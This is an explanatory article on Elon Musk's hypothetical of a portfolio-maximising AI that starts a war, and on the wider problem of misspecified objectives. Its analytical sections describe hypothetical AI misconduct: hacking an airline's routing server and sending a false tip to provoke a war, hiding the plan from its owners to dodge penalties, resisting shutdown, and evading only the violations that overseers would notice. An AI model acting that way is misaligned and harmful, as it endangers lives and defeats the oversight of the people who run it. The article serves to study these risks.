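# Elon Musk's scenario of an investment AI that starts a war to raise the value of its portfolio

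## What Musk said in 2016 and 2017

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, has described a hypothetical AI whose task is to make an investment portfolio as valuable as possible. The AI bets on defence companies and against consumer companies, then starts a war to make both bets pay off.

Musk told the story in *Lo and Behold*, Werner Herzog's documentary about the internet, which came out in August 2016, and again at a meeting of US state governors on 15 July 2017. The two versions differ in who owns the portfolio, how the war starts and what the example is meant to illustrate. The usual summary, in which a hedge fund's AI starts a war with fake news, mixes the two versions and combines remarks that Musk made separately.

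### The trade

A portfolio is the set of assets an investor holds. Going long on an asset means holding it to gain if its price rises. Someone who buys a share at $100 and sells it at $120 makes $20. Going short means betting that the price will fall. The short seller borrows a share, sells it at $100, buys one back when the price drops to $90, and returns it to the lender, keeping $10 minus the lender's fee. If the price rises instead, the short seller loses money, and the potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no ceiling.

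A hedge fund is a private investment fund, open mainly to institutions and wealthy people, that can borrow and sell short more freely than an ordinary fund. An AI's objective is the quantity its designers set it to maximize. Musk calls this a "utility function", a term from economics and decision theory for a rule that gives every outcome a score.

A war would tend to help such a portfolio because governments that are fighting, or expect to fight, order more weapons. Investors then expect arms manufacturers to make larger profits and pay more for their shares. Consumer companies may lose sales, because households in wartime may face higher fuel prices, higher taxes and shortages, and may put off buying a car or a holiday. Neither effect is certain. If everyone already expects the war, defence shares may have risen before it begins, and people still buy food and soap during a war.

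As a made-up example, suppose the AI buys $100 million of defence shares and sells short $100 million of consumer shares. If war breaks out, and defence shares rise by 20% while consumer shares fall by 10%, the AI gains $20 million on the first bet and $10 million on the second. More generally, with *D* dollars long and *C* dollars short, the gain before costs is *D* × *d* − *C* × *c*, where *d* and *c* are the proportional changes in defence and consumer share prices. When *C* equals *D*, an equal percentage fall in both groups leaves no net loss, because the gain on the short position cancels the loss on the long one. The AI then gains only if defence shares do better than consumer shares, and a war could widen that gap.

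A human fund manager who expected a war might make the same trade. The manager has to forecast the war, though, while the AI in Musk's scenario buys first and then causes the war.

### The 2016 version

*Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (Hackett, 2016), published in *Fortune* two days before the release of Herzog's film, includes the clip from the film and quotes Musk. He begins by saying that the biggest risk is not that an AI will "develop a will of its own" but that "it will follow the will of people that establish its utility function". If those people have not thought the function through, he says, the outcome could be bad even when their intent is benign.

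Musk then imagines a "hedge fund or private equity fund" that wants its AI only to "maximize the value of my portfolio". The AI could decide that the best way to do this is "to short consumer stocks, go long defense stocks, and start a war". Musk adds that this would "obviously be quite bad". The film cuts to a statue of a Cylon in SpaceX's reception area. Cylons are murderous machines in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. Herzog says in voiceover that such an attack would be much more prosaic than an invasion by these aliens.

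In this short description, Musk does not say how the AI would start the war, and he does not mention false news, hacking or a real event. His pairing of a hedge fund with a private equity fund is also a little loose, since a private equity fund typically buys whole companies, runs them for some years and sells them, and has little reason to short listed shares. The hedge fund fits the trade better, which may be why people remember that part.

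Robert Harris had already written about a hedge fund with a dangerous AI in his 2011 novel *The Fear Index*, in which a Geneva fund's trading program profits from fear in the markets and escapes its creator's control. Musk did not mention the book in the quoted clip or when he spoke to the governors, and the resemblance alone is not evidence that he drew on it.

### The 2017 session

Musk told the story a second time at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, in the closing session on the afternoon of Saturday 15 July 2017. More than 30 governors attended the meeting, according to the association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*, and Vice President Mike Pence and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, also spoke there. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada and the association's incoming chair, hosted Musk's session. The association's *Nevada Governor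 Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear* advertised the subject as new technology in energy and transport. Nevada had a direct interest in both because Tesla was building its battery factory there.

AI came up at two separate points in the session. The Singju Post, a website that publishes transcripts of talks and interviews, has the fullest transcript. In it, Sandoval asks whether robots will take everybody's jobs. Musk replies that people should be very concerned about AI, that governments should regulate it before the harm occurs, and that robots will be able to do everything better than humans. He also says that people won't react until they see robots killing people in the street, but he doesn't mention a portfolio or a war in this answer.

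The conversation then moves to production of Tesla's Model 3, and five governors ask about home batteries and solar power, the hacking of cars, the effect of cheap petrol on electric vehicles, the pressure of other people's expectations, and NASA. John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, then returns to AI. He reads back his note of Musk's earlier remark that AI is a fundamental, existential risk, checks that he has it right, and asks how a group of leaders should deal with something so large.

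Musk's advice is to start by learning as much as possible. He points to the speed of recent progress, with the victories of DeepMind's program AlphaGo at the board game Go and with robots that learn to walk within hours. Then he turns to what he considers most dangerous, and the passage runs in this order:

1. The greatest danger is "a deep intelligence in the network", which is hard to grasp because it is not a physical thing.
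2. Such an intelligence could bring about a war with fake news, bogus press releases and spoofed email accounts, or in Musk's words "just by manipulating information". (Spoofing an email account means sending messages that appear to come from someone else's address.) "The pen is mightier than the sword", Musk adds.
3. He introduces an example and at once qualifies it: "I do not think this actually occurred". It is purely hypothetical, he says, and jokes that he is digging his own grave.
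4. He recalls the "second Malaysian airliner", shot down near the border between Ukraine and Russia, and says that it greatly increased tension between Russia and the European Union.
5. He supposes an AI whose task is to maximise the value of a portfolio of stocks. One way would be to "go long on defense, short on consumer, start a war".
6. He asks how it could do that, and answers that it could hack into the airline's "aircraft routing server", send the plane over a war zone, and then send an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead.

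The disclaimer is easy to misread out of context. Musk seems to have noticed mid-sentence that the 30 governors in his audience might think he was accusing an AI of having brought down a real airliner, and he was guarding against that. He was not withdrawing his general claim that an AI could start a war.

Musk also uses the example for a different purpose here. In the film it illustrates a badly chosen objective, and the story includes the people who chose it. Before the governors, he uses it to answer a question he has just asked himself, about what harm an intelligence could do if it exists only in a network. He says it can deceive people who have weapons. He never mentions the fund or who set the objective.

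### Flight MH17

The airliner was Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. It came down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, about three years before Musk's talk, and all 298 people on board died. Musk called it the second because the airline had already lost flight MH370, which disappeared in March 2014.

Official bodies have since established most of what happened. In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the warhead of a Buk, a ground-launched anti-aircraft missile, had destroyed the plane. In 2016 a Dutch-led international team of criminal investigators traced the launch to a field controlled by pro-Russian separatists and found that the launcher had come from Russia. In 2018 the team identified the launcher as belonging to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a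 Ukrainian, in their absence, of murder and acquitted a fourth man.

Two international bodies have also ruled against the Russian state. In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of the aircraft. Russia denies any part in it and has appealed against the council's decision to the International Court of Justice.

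These findings involve no AI, hacked server or anonymous tip. The plane also did not need a false route to reach the war zone, because it was on a normal airway just above the airspace that Ukraine had closed. Many other airliners crossed the region the same day. Musk's hypothetical is close to the findings on one point, because the Dutch court thought that the missile's crew had probably mistaken the plane for a military aircraft, which is the mistake that the AI's tip would be meant to cause.

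MH17 is a weaker model of how to start a war. The fighting in eastern Ukraine had been going on for months, and the shooting-down led to more sanctions against Russia but not to a war between Russia and the EU. Musk claimed only that it had raised tensions. He also did not explain how a false route would get past the pilots and the air traffic controllers, who would both have seen it.

### Transcripts and summaries

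The Singju Post's transcript of the 2017 session is good evidence for the order of the discussion, but its exact wording is unreliable. The key sentence describes the imagined system as one "that was hit with, AI is always to maximize" a portfolio's value, which makes no sense as written. The transcript also gives Nevada's incentives for the Tesla factory as $13 billion, while The Nevada Independent gives $1.3 billion. Musk's own arithmetic in the transcript, $50 million to $60 million a year over 20 years, fits the smaller figure.

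The garbled words probably stand for "goal" or "objective", though it is uncertain which one Musk used. GeekWire, a technology news site that covered the talk, paraphrased the line as an AI with the objective of maximising a portfolio's value, and the 2016 clip has nearly the same idea in clear wording.

Another transcript, the e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, is more misleading. The team presents it as the full transcript of Musk's discussion of AI at the conference, but it contains only his reply to Sandoval about jobs. It omits Hickenlooper's question and everything about war, so a reader who relied on it would reasonably conclude that Musk never told the governors the story.

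News reports compressed the passage in ways that changed it. GeekWire presented the war remarks as following from Sandoval's question, without mentioning Hickenlooper, and described the portfolio as already "heavy on defense stocks". The change to the portfolio matters because in Musk's telling the AI starts with only an instruction to maximise value, and chooses both the defence shares and the war as means to that end. If the portfolio is full of defence shares from the start, a human has already made the first of those choices.

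*Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017), published in *Fortune* on the day of the talk, quotes the sentence about fake news and fake press releases. It then summarises the example as an AI that raises the value of defence investments by using "hacking and disinformation to trigger a war". This fairly describes a hacked server and a false tip, but Morris left out the airliner, and a reader who has just seen the quotation will naturally assume that the disinformation is fake news.

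Musk mentions fake news as part of his general claim, just before he introduces the portfolio. The investment AI in his 2017 version alters a flight path and deceives whoever controls the missile, but it publishes nothing. The hedge fund appears only in the 2016 version, where Musk does not say how the AI would start the war.

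## How governors, reporters and researchers responded

### Ducey's objection

Nobody in the room discussed the portfolio example. As soon as Musk finished it, Sandoval said time was running short and called on Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, who wanted to talk about regulation.

Musk had already argued for regulating AI in his answer about jobs, mainly because of competition. He said that a company that stops to check that its AI is safe will fall behind rivals that don't, and its shareholders will ask why. A regulator could make all the companies pause together. He compared this with the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees American aircraft makers, and said that even extreme libertarians would want somebody to keep an eye on those companies.

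Ducey's reply appears in The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*. He said he had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations and was surprised that Musk wanted new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". As an analogy, he said that if someone came up with an explosive gas that had no colour, smell or taste, people would want to ban it, and then there would be no natural gas. Ducey accepted that Musk had given examples of how AI could be an existential threat, but he still didn't understand what sort of regulation Musk had in mind, beyond telling companies to slow down.

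Musk answered that a new agency should first "gain insight" into what AI developers were doing, and write safety rules only once it understood the situation. This partly answers Ducey's objection, since an agency that begins by collecting information is not yet regulating blindly. The rest of the objection remains, because Musk named no rule that the agency might later write. He also did not explain how the agency would detect the investment AI he had just described, whose owner might not want to show a regulator its trading system.

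Musk expected most AI companies, though not his own, to "squawk" that regulation would stifle innovation and push the work to China. He said that Boeing and carmakers had not moved, and that companies leave only when the rules are really overbearing. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Boeing needs the FAA's approval to sell to American airlines wherever it builds its planes, and an aircraft factory is hard to move. It also leaves out foreign competitors, which could overtake a regulated American company even if no company moved.

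On the same day, Musk was asking some governors to loosen a different set of rules, those on selling cars directly to customers. The Associated Press reported that he met privately with John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that Tesla says stops it from selling cars there. Direct sales also came up in his private meetings with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut.

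Hickenlooper, whose question had led to the portfolio example, was more impressed than Ducey. He spoke to NPR the following Tuesday, in an interview published as KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He said that the room had gone silent and that he had felt in the presence of an Alexander Graham Bell or a Thomas Edison. He suggested that governors from both parties work through possible solutions together. He described the dangers of weapons and of attacks on a city's electricity and water, but did not mention the portfolio example. The National Governors Association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* (2017) mentions Musk's session in one sentence and omits his warning about AI.

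### The press coverage

Most reporters led with killer robots or existential risk. The headline of Ghose's *Elon Musk* (2017), in Live Science, mentioned robots "killing people", and CleanTechnica's *Musk Warns Governors About Homicidal Robots & Other AI Dangers* (2017) called them "homicidal". In *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*, Michelle Rindels wrote in The Nevada Independent that Musk worried less about robots taking people's jobs than about robots killing them. NPR's first report, which ran as KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, had "existential risk" in its headline. Axios' *Elon Musk* (2017) instead led with his prediction that cars would have no steering wheels in 20 years.

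The emphasis on robots is odd, because Musk mentioned them to illustrate how slowly people react, and the danger he ranked highest comes from AI without a physical body. But the line about robots was short and vivid, and it came first. To use the portfolio example, reporters had to explain short selling, a real airliner, and the disclaimer about it, which probably discouraged many of them.

Some reports mentioned an AI starting a war but left out the investment portfolio and gave the AI no other motive. The Associated Press story, which CBS News also carried, had a single clause about a network intelligence that can start wars by manipulating information. Higgins's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*, in The Wall Street Journal, named the loss of all human jobs and an AI that sparks a war as two of Musk's worst cases.

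GeekWire and *Fortune* carried the example, and both changed it. In GeekWire's version, the AI starts with a portfolio full of defence shares. In *Fortune*, Morris left out the bet against consumer shares and the instruction to maximise value. He also introduced the danger as AI that "could be incentivized to harm humans", whereas in Musk's story the AI's only incentive is to raise the portfolio's value, and the deaths are a by-product.

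Reporters also differed in how accurately they covered Ducey's objection. KPBS printed its main point, but Rindels reported that Ducey asked how governors should respond to the threat of rogue robots, which makes his challenge to Musk sound like a request for advice.

### What researchers objected to

The fullest set of expert replies is in Scharping's (2017) *Discover* magazine article, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, which collected statements from five people. They responded to Musk's alarm in general, and none of them addressed the portfolio scenario. The article quotes Musk on killer robots and early regulation but does not mention the portfolio, so the five may never have heard of it.

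Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Musk's concern with existential threats a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He opposed a new regulator and instead wanted better public information, along with research on "AI guardians", AI systems that check whether other AI systems obey the law. A guardian might in principle stop an investment AI from hacking an airline, though Etzioni did not discuss such a case.

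Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, also found Musk alarmist but agreed with him that governments should start regulating. Walsh wanted them to begin with "the stupid AI we have today", and the harms he listed included biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the distortion of political debate online. The last of these is similar to Musk's remark about manipulating information.

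Martin Ford, the author of *Rise of the Robots*, thought Musk's fears were legitimate but remote, and that immediate regulation would be a mistake because the United States could not afford to fall behind China. Musk's point about Boeing concerned companies moving abroad, so it doesn't address Ford's objection. Ford also expected AI to be used in cybercrime and cyberwarfare well before any superintelligence existed. Musk's 2017 version of the scenario depends on a cyberattack, so if Ford was right, at least that step could happen without superintelligence.

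Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, said that machines have no values of their own and that "machine values are human values". She concluded that a wider range of people should help develop AI. Her premise is compatible with Musk's story, because the AI's goal of making money is a human one.

Raja Chatila, who chaired an AI ethics initiative at the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, gave the reply closest to the scenario's moral. He warned of "large-scale negative and unintended consequences" from placing growth and shareholder value above the flourishing of society. However, he was referring to the priorities of the companies and societies that build AI, not to an AI that pursues shareholder value by itself. He recommended transparency, accountability, and measures of success that include human well-being.

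Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, made a different argument, telling NPR that the desire to dominate others goes with testosterone, not intelligence, and that AI systems will have no testosterone. This argument addresses stories in which machines want power. The investment AI has no desire for power over anyone, and in the 2016 version Musk had expressly set aside the idea of an AI with a will of its own.

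NPR's technology reporter came closest to discussing the war itself. On *Morning Edition*, Shahani said that we were far away from something like *The Terminator*, "AI that could start a war". In Musk's scenario, however, humans do all the fighting and the AI only has to deceive them, whereas the machines in *The Terminator* fight humans themselves. The host, David Greene, called Musk's warning "remarkably vague", which was a fair description of the parts that most news reports had repeated.

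The philosopher Don Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, gave a longer argument against the speech. He also did not address the portfolio, but one of his points applies to it. Howard expected AI to remain specialised, with one system for driving and another for translation, because that is what customers pay for. Musk's scenario requires an AI with a narrow objective but very broad abilities, so it would fail if Howard were right, because a program that can only trade shares cannot break into an airline's computers. Howard's forecast has not held up, since the strongest systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that write software, prove theorems and operate computers.

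Howard's other main objection is to reasoning about infinite stakes. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it produces an infinite expected loss, and no benefit could justify the risk. People would then have to reject every invention, because each carries some minute chance of catastrophe. This is a good reason to use the phrase "existential risk" carefully, but the objection doesn't apply to the portfolio example, which requires only an ordinary war.

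Several critics based their arguments on AI arriving slowly. Walsh had surveyed 300 leading researchers, and most thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away, in 2067 or later. Ford put the dangers Musk described at least 30 to 50 years off. Those dates now look much too late. By the end of 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Walsh's conclusion that superintelligence needed no immediate attention depended on having half a century to prepare, and few people who follow the field would count on that today.

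### Zuckerberg and the third world war

Eight days after the governors' meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, answered questions in a live broadcast. According to The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg's understanding of AI is 'limited'* (2017), a viewer mentioned a recent interview in which Musk had named AI as his largest fear. Zuckerberg said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called it "pretty irresponsible". Lui (2017) reported that he also said people need to be careful about what they build and how others will use it.

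Musk responded on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted, without naming Musk, about his optimism for AI in health care and self-driving cars and about a prize that a Facebook research paper had won.

Neither man mentioned the portfolio in this exchange. Vanian (2017) made the link in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, telling *Fortune*'s readers that Musk had given the governors a scenario similar to the one in Herzog's film, and then quoting the film's line about a hedge fund. Vanian was right to treat them as two tellings, but he summed up their common point as AI leading to wars "if used unethically". That describes misuse, in which a person intends the harm, whereas the fund in Musk's scenario is meant only to produce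 a better return.

The disagreement between Zuckerberg and Musk did little to test either man's view. Zuckerberg objected to the tone of the warnings and pointed to benefits that Musk had not denied. Musk questioned Zuckerberg's competence and gave no argument.

Musk returned to AI and war in September, in posts that people can easily confuse with the portfolio scenario. On 1 September, Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that AI was the future of all mankind and that whoever led in it would rule the world. Three days later, Musk shared an article about the speech. The Moscow Times reported that he wrote that competition between countries for superiority in AI was, in his opinion, the "most likely cause of WW3". Gajanan (2017), in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, also linked the danger to countries stepping up their competition over AI.

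In a further post, Musk added that an AI, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win. Like the investment AI, the AI in this September post chooses violence as a means to a goal. But it is trying to win a war for its own side, has no portfolio, and doesn't need to trick anybody into fighting. The posts also fit poorly with what Musk had told Ducey in July, when he dismissed China as an excuse that companies would use against regulation.

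### What the governors remembered

Frost (2026) was still recommending the interview in June 2026, in *The Elon Interview That Everyone Should Read*, as one of Musk's starkest warnings, but misidentified Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, as the governor of New Mexico. Most of the governors who attended seem to have retained less of the interview than Frost did.

For the 2025 article *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*, NBC News reporters asked people who had attended the meeting what they remembered. The article quotes the portfolio example at length and gives "goal" for the word garbled in the 2017 transcript. Of nearly 20 governors from the meeting, only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia, the association's outgoing chair in 2017, gave a detailed account. He said Musk had "scared a lot of the governors in the room" and had been very dark about AI. Others remembered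 the session but found it unremarkable. Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota recalled only that Musk was worried about AI, and had forgotten asking him a question about petrol prices. Scott Pattison, who ran the association at the time, did not remember the speech.

By 2025 Musk was cutting federal agencies for President Trump, and several former governors declined to discuss his rise in politics, so some may have stayed silent out of tact. McAuliffe, a Democrat, openly criticized the cuts, which could have affected his memory. But his account agrees with that of Hickenlooper, who told NPR within days of the event that the room was spellbound and no one knew what to say.

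## What the example shows about a badly specified goal

Goal misspecification means giving a system an objective that leaves out or misstates something its designers care about. The fund managers in Musk's 2016 version ask only for a more valuable portfolio, because it wouldn't occur to them that they had to rule out starting a war.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had already made the general argument in 2014. He wrote one of the replies on the website Edge to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which described the warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking as part of a mythology that resembles religion. Russell conceded that many arguments for worrying about AI were bad, especially those in which machines become conscious and turn evil. His own argument assumes only a system that is very good at choosing actions that score highly on an objective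 written by a human.

Russell argued that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in an outcome, a system optimising it will often set the others to extreme values, and that people may find the solution terrible if they care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He added that a capable system will try to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help it finish its task. An investment AI would have the same reason to stop its owners from switching it off before its war began.

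A system can push a variable to an extreme when its objective leaves that variable out. If changing the variable raises the score at all, the system has no reason to stop until the gains run out. *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with an AI that has to produce as many smiles as possible, and so makes each smiling face as tiny as it can. In Musk's story, the objective depends only on the portfolio's value, so the AI can sacrifice anything else to raise it, including people's lives.

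Russell wrote "often", and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that his claim is not obviously true when the system only has to reach ordinary values. An AI told to earn 8% a year might just buy some shares and bonds. But if ordinary investing has a 50% chance of reaching 8% and a war has a 60% chance, an AI that maximises its chance of hitting even this modest target will choose the war.

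Musk's 2016 version opened by contrasting an AI that has a will of its own with one that follows a badly chosen objective, the same contrast Russell's argument draws. Eleven days after the film came out, Solon (2016) told Guardian readers in *The Rise of Robots* to forget evil AI because the real risk was "far more insidious". Russell's new research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, posted the article on its website.

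### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. A fund has $1 billion, and ordinary investing has an expected gain of $80 million. The fund's AI could instead buy $500 million of defence shares and sell short $500 million of consumer shares. If a war starts, defence shares rise by 20% and consumer shares fall by 15%, so the two bets gain $100 million and $75 million, or $175 million in total. Without a war, the two bets together lose $20 million.

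Let *p* be the probability that the AI succeeds in causing a war. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is:

175*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 195*p* − 20

The war plan has a higher expected value than the $80 million from ordinary investing once *p* exceeds about 51%. At *p* = 0.6 it is worth $97 million, which is $17 million more, so an AI that maximises only the expected value of the portfolio will choose it.

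Suppose the war would do $100 billion of harm to other people. At *p* = 0.6, the expected harm is $60 billion, about 3,500 times the AI's $17 million advantage. The AI would drop the plan if its objective counted every $10,000 of harm to others as a $3 loss to the fund, a weight of about 0.03%. Even if the AI were certain to succeed, a weight of 0.1% would be enough to make it drop the plan.

The designers could prevent this particular war by giving other people even a little weight in the AI's goal, without an accurate theory of what a human life is worth. The necessary weight grows with the fund, though. If the fund were 100 times larger, with the same percentage returns, the same war would raise its expected returns by $1.7 billion, and it would take a weight of nearly 3% to change the AI's choice.

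A penalty can also reverse the choice. If the plan carries more than a 1.7% chance of a $1 billion fine, the expected cost is more than $17 million, and ordinary investing becomes the better option. But if the AI can cut the chance of a fine to 1%, the war plan is better again, by $7 million, so the penalty also gives the AI a reason to hide what it did. In a 2026 interview with Musk on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that people can catch today's models when they cheat on tasks, but that this will become harder as the models get smarter.

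To deter the AI, the fine also has to come out of the portfolio. If a court sends the managers to prison, the AI's score doesn't change. A $1 billion fine wouldn't deter the larger fund's AI even if the fund were certain to be fined, because that fund expects to gain $1.7 billion.

Designers could instead forbid the AI to start wars. It would then look for the next most profitable plan, which might be to short an airline and ground its planes, or to buy wheat and ruin a harvest. The designers could ban those plans too, but they would have to think of each one before the AI did. The plans they miss are likely to be strange. According to *Edge instantiation*, the highest-scoring solutions tend to lie at the extreme edge of what is possible, far from the examples the designers had in mind.

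### Whose goal it was

The war may not be a case of misspecification, since the managers wanted a profit and the AI made one. In the film, Musk has them say that a profit is all they want.

The economist Anton Korinek and the AI policy researcher Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). An AI has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it harms anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals take into account the welfare of everybody it affects. An AI can have direct alignment without social alignment when it imposes externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and receive no compensation.

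Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and then discovers that it increases political polarisation. In one version Mark is dismayed, and they treat this as a problem of direct alignment, because the goal he gave the system was too narrow for his own purposes. In another version he keeps running the same system anyway, and they call this a failure of social alignment.

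The same test works for Musk's fund. If the war horrifies the managers, they misspecified their goal, because the AI understood and carried out an instruction that didn't capture what they wanted. If they don't mind the war and keep the $175 million, the AI did what they wanted and the failure is a social one. If they wanted a war from the start and used the AI to cause it, that is misuse. Musk says in the film that the outcome could be bad even when the intent is benign, which suggests that he was imagining horrified managers. In the 2017 version he doesn't say who set the objective, so any of these descriptions could fit.

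These cases need different remedies. Horrified managers have their own reasons to pay for a better objective, but indifferent managers don't, so someone else has to constrain them. Korinek and Balwit suggest taxes on activities that society wants less of, bans on those it doesn't want at all, and rules that apply directly to AI systems as well as to their operators. Neither a better objective nor closer obedience helps with misuse, because an AI with perfect direct alignment would be more useful to an owner who wanted a war.

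Korinek and Balwit accept that a society can't agree on a complete ranking of outcomes, so they ask an AI to respect only the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees. Those clearly include preferring peace to a slightly better return on one portfolio. Enforcing that preference may be harder, since the war might kill people in a country that has no power over the fund.

### Cost-plus contracts and petrol

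Musk made a similar argument about people in the 2017 session. When Asa Hutchinson, the governor of Arkansas, asked him about NASA, Musk criticised its cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers a company's costs and adds a percentage as profit. At 10%, a company earns $100 million on a project that costs $1 billion and $200 million on one that costs $2 billion.

In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk says that contractors on these terms "become cost maximizers". Good people end up increasing the bill because the contract rewards them for it. If the government adds a few silly requirements that double the price, the contractor will always say yes. Musk wanted NASA to pay for concrete milestones instead and to keep at least two companies competing. He had a commercial interest in this advice because SpaceX had won such contracts.

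The customer sets the terms of a cost-plus contract and also loses by them, so this is a failure of direct alignment. Musk's earlier answer about petrol prices fits social alignment better, because drivers and oil companies get what they want while other people bear part of the harm. He said that the price of petrol doesn't include the harm that burning it may do to the atmosphere and oceans. He called this an "unpriced externality" and said that the price therefore "does not drive the right behavior".

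Musk didn't connect either answer with AI, and the comparison has limits. A contractor's engineers have a financial incentive, but they also have consciences and fear prison, so few of them would destroy a launch pad to increase the bill. The AI in Musk's story has no such restraints unless somebody builds them in.

### Objections to the scenario

One objection to the example is that an AI clever enough to start a war would surely know that its owners didn't want one. This objection is stronger now than in 2017. Korinek and Balwit still expected AI systems to struggle with ambiguous instructions, and imagined a phone assistant that calls a man's boss at 11 p.m. when he meant to call his brother. Current language models are much better at working out what people mean.

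However, an AI can know what its owners want without having a reason to do it. If its objective contains only the portfolio's value, knowing that its owners would object to a war mainly helps it hide the plan from them. Developers can try to train an AI to care about what people mean, but the blogger Scott Alexander explained why this is difficult in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a response to the goal Musk had chosen for his new AI company, xAI. Developers reward some actions and punish others, but many goals fit the same pattern of rewards, so they can't be sure which one the AI has learned. For example, one investment AI might learn to respect its owners' wishes, while another might learn to avoid only the violations they would notice. The two behave identically as long as the owners notice every violation.

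As Howard's argument implies, a program that could only trade shares couldn't start the war in Musk's scenario, so one sensible precaution is to give an AI only the tools it needs. But a fund has commercial reasons to provide more, because an AI will probably invest better if it can also read the news, write software and email companies.

Developers have also been less cautious than some experts expected. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that in 2023 Yann LeCun said companies would never connect AI systems to the internet and let them do whatever they want. By 2025 OpenAI had released agents that could work with a user's email, and outsiders soon found ways to make ChatGPT leak private messages.

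Lanier made a related objection in the essay that prompted Russell's reply. He argued that the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that does the physical damage. If cheap assassination drones existed, society would need to control them whether teenagers or an AI sent them out. The actuator in Musk's 2017 version is a missile launcher. Lanier's reasoning supports better security for airline computers and better checks by missile crews, which would also help against human attackers. These are good measures, but they protect only the targets that people have thought to secure, and the AI can look for others.

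War is also a risky way to make money. On the invented figures, an AI with *p* = 0.6 has a 40% chance of losing $20 million, and a real war might close the stock exchange or bankrupt the fund's broker. The loss of MH17 did not start a new war, so the chance of starting one by diverting a single airliner is probably far below 51%. If so, the AI would stick to ordinary investing.

Larger bets would lower that threshold. If the AI could double both positions to $1 billion, while ordinary investing still earned $80 million, the war plan would be worth choosing once *p* passed 31%. If *p* were below about 10%, larger bets wouldn't help, because the trade would lose money on average.

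Making the AI dislike risk could backfire. At *p* = 0.6, the standard deviation of the gain, a measure of how much the gain could vary, is about $96 million. The AI could avoid this risk by abandoning the plan, but it could also reduce it by making the war more likely. At *p* = 0.95, the expected gain rises to about $165 million and the standard deviation falls to about $42 million. The title of *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* suggests that reducing variance can be dangerous.

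The risk does make war unlikely to be the best plan for most funds. But people are then safe only because the plan is unprofitable, and it could become profitable as AI gets better at hacking and deception.

### Curiosity as an objective

Musk later proposed giving AI a different objective. In July 2023, soon after launching xAI, he said that the safest approach was probably to make an AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truthful". He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

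In Russell's terms, Musk had changed the objective from portfolio value to knowledge, which still left out human welfare. Human welfare matters to such an AI only as far as happy people are interesting. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He preferred an AI that follows orders, since its owner can at least tell it to stop. But an obedient AI would also obey an owner who wanted a war.

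Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because keeping humans healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. They also doubt that xAI could give an AI that goal. After xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode is good evidence that developers can't reliably predict how a chatbot will apply an instruction, but weaker evidence about what a far more capable AI would pursue.

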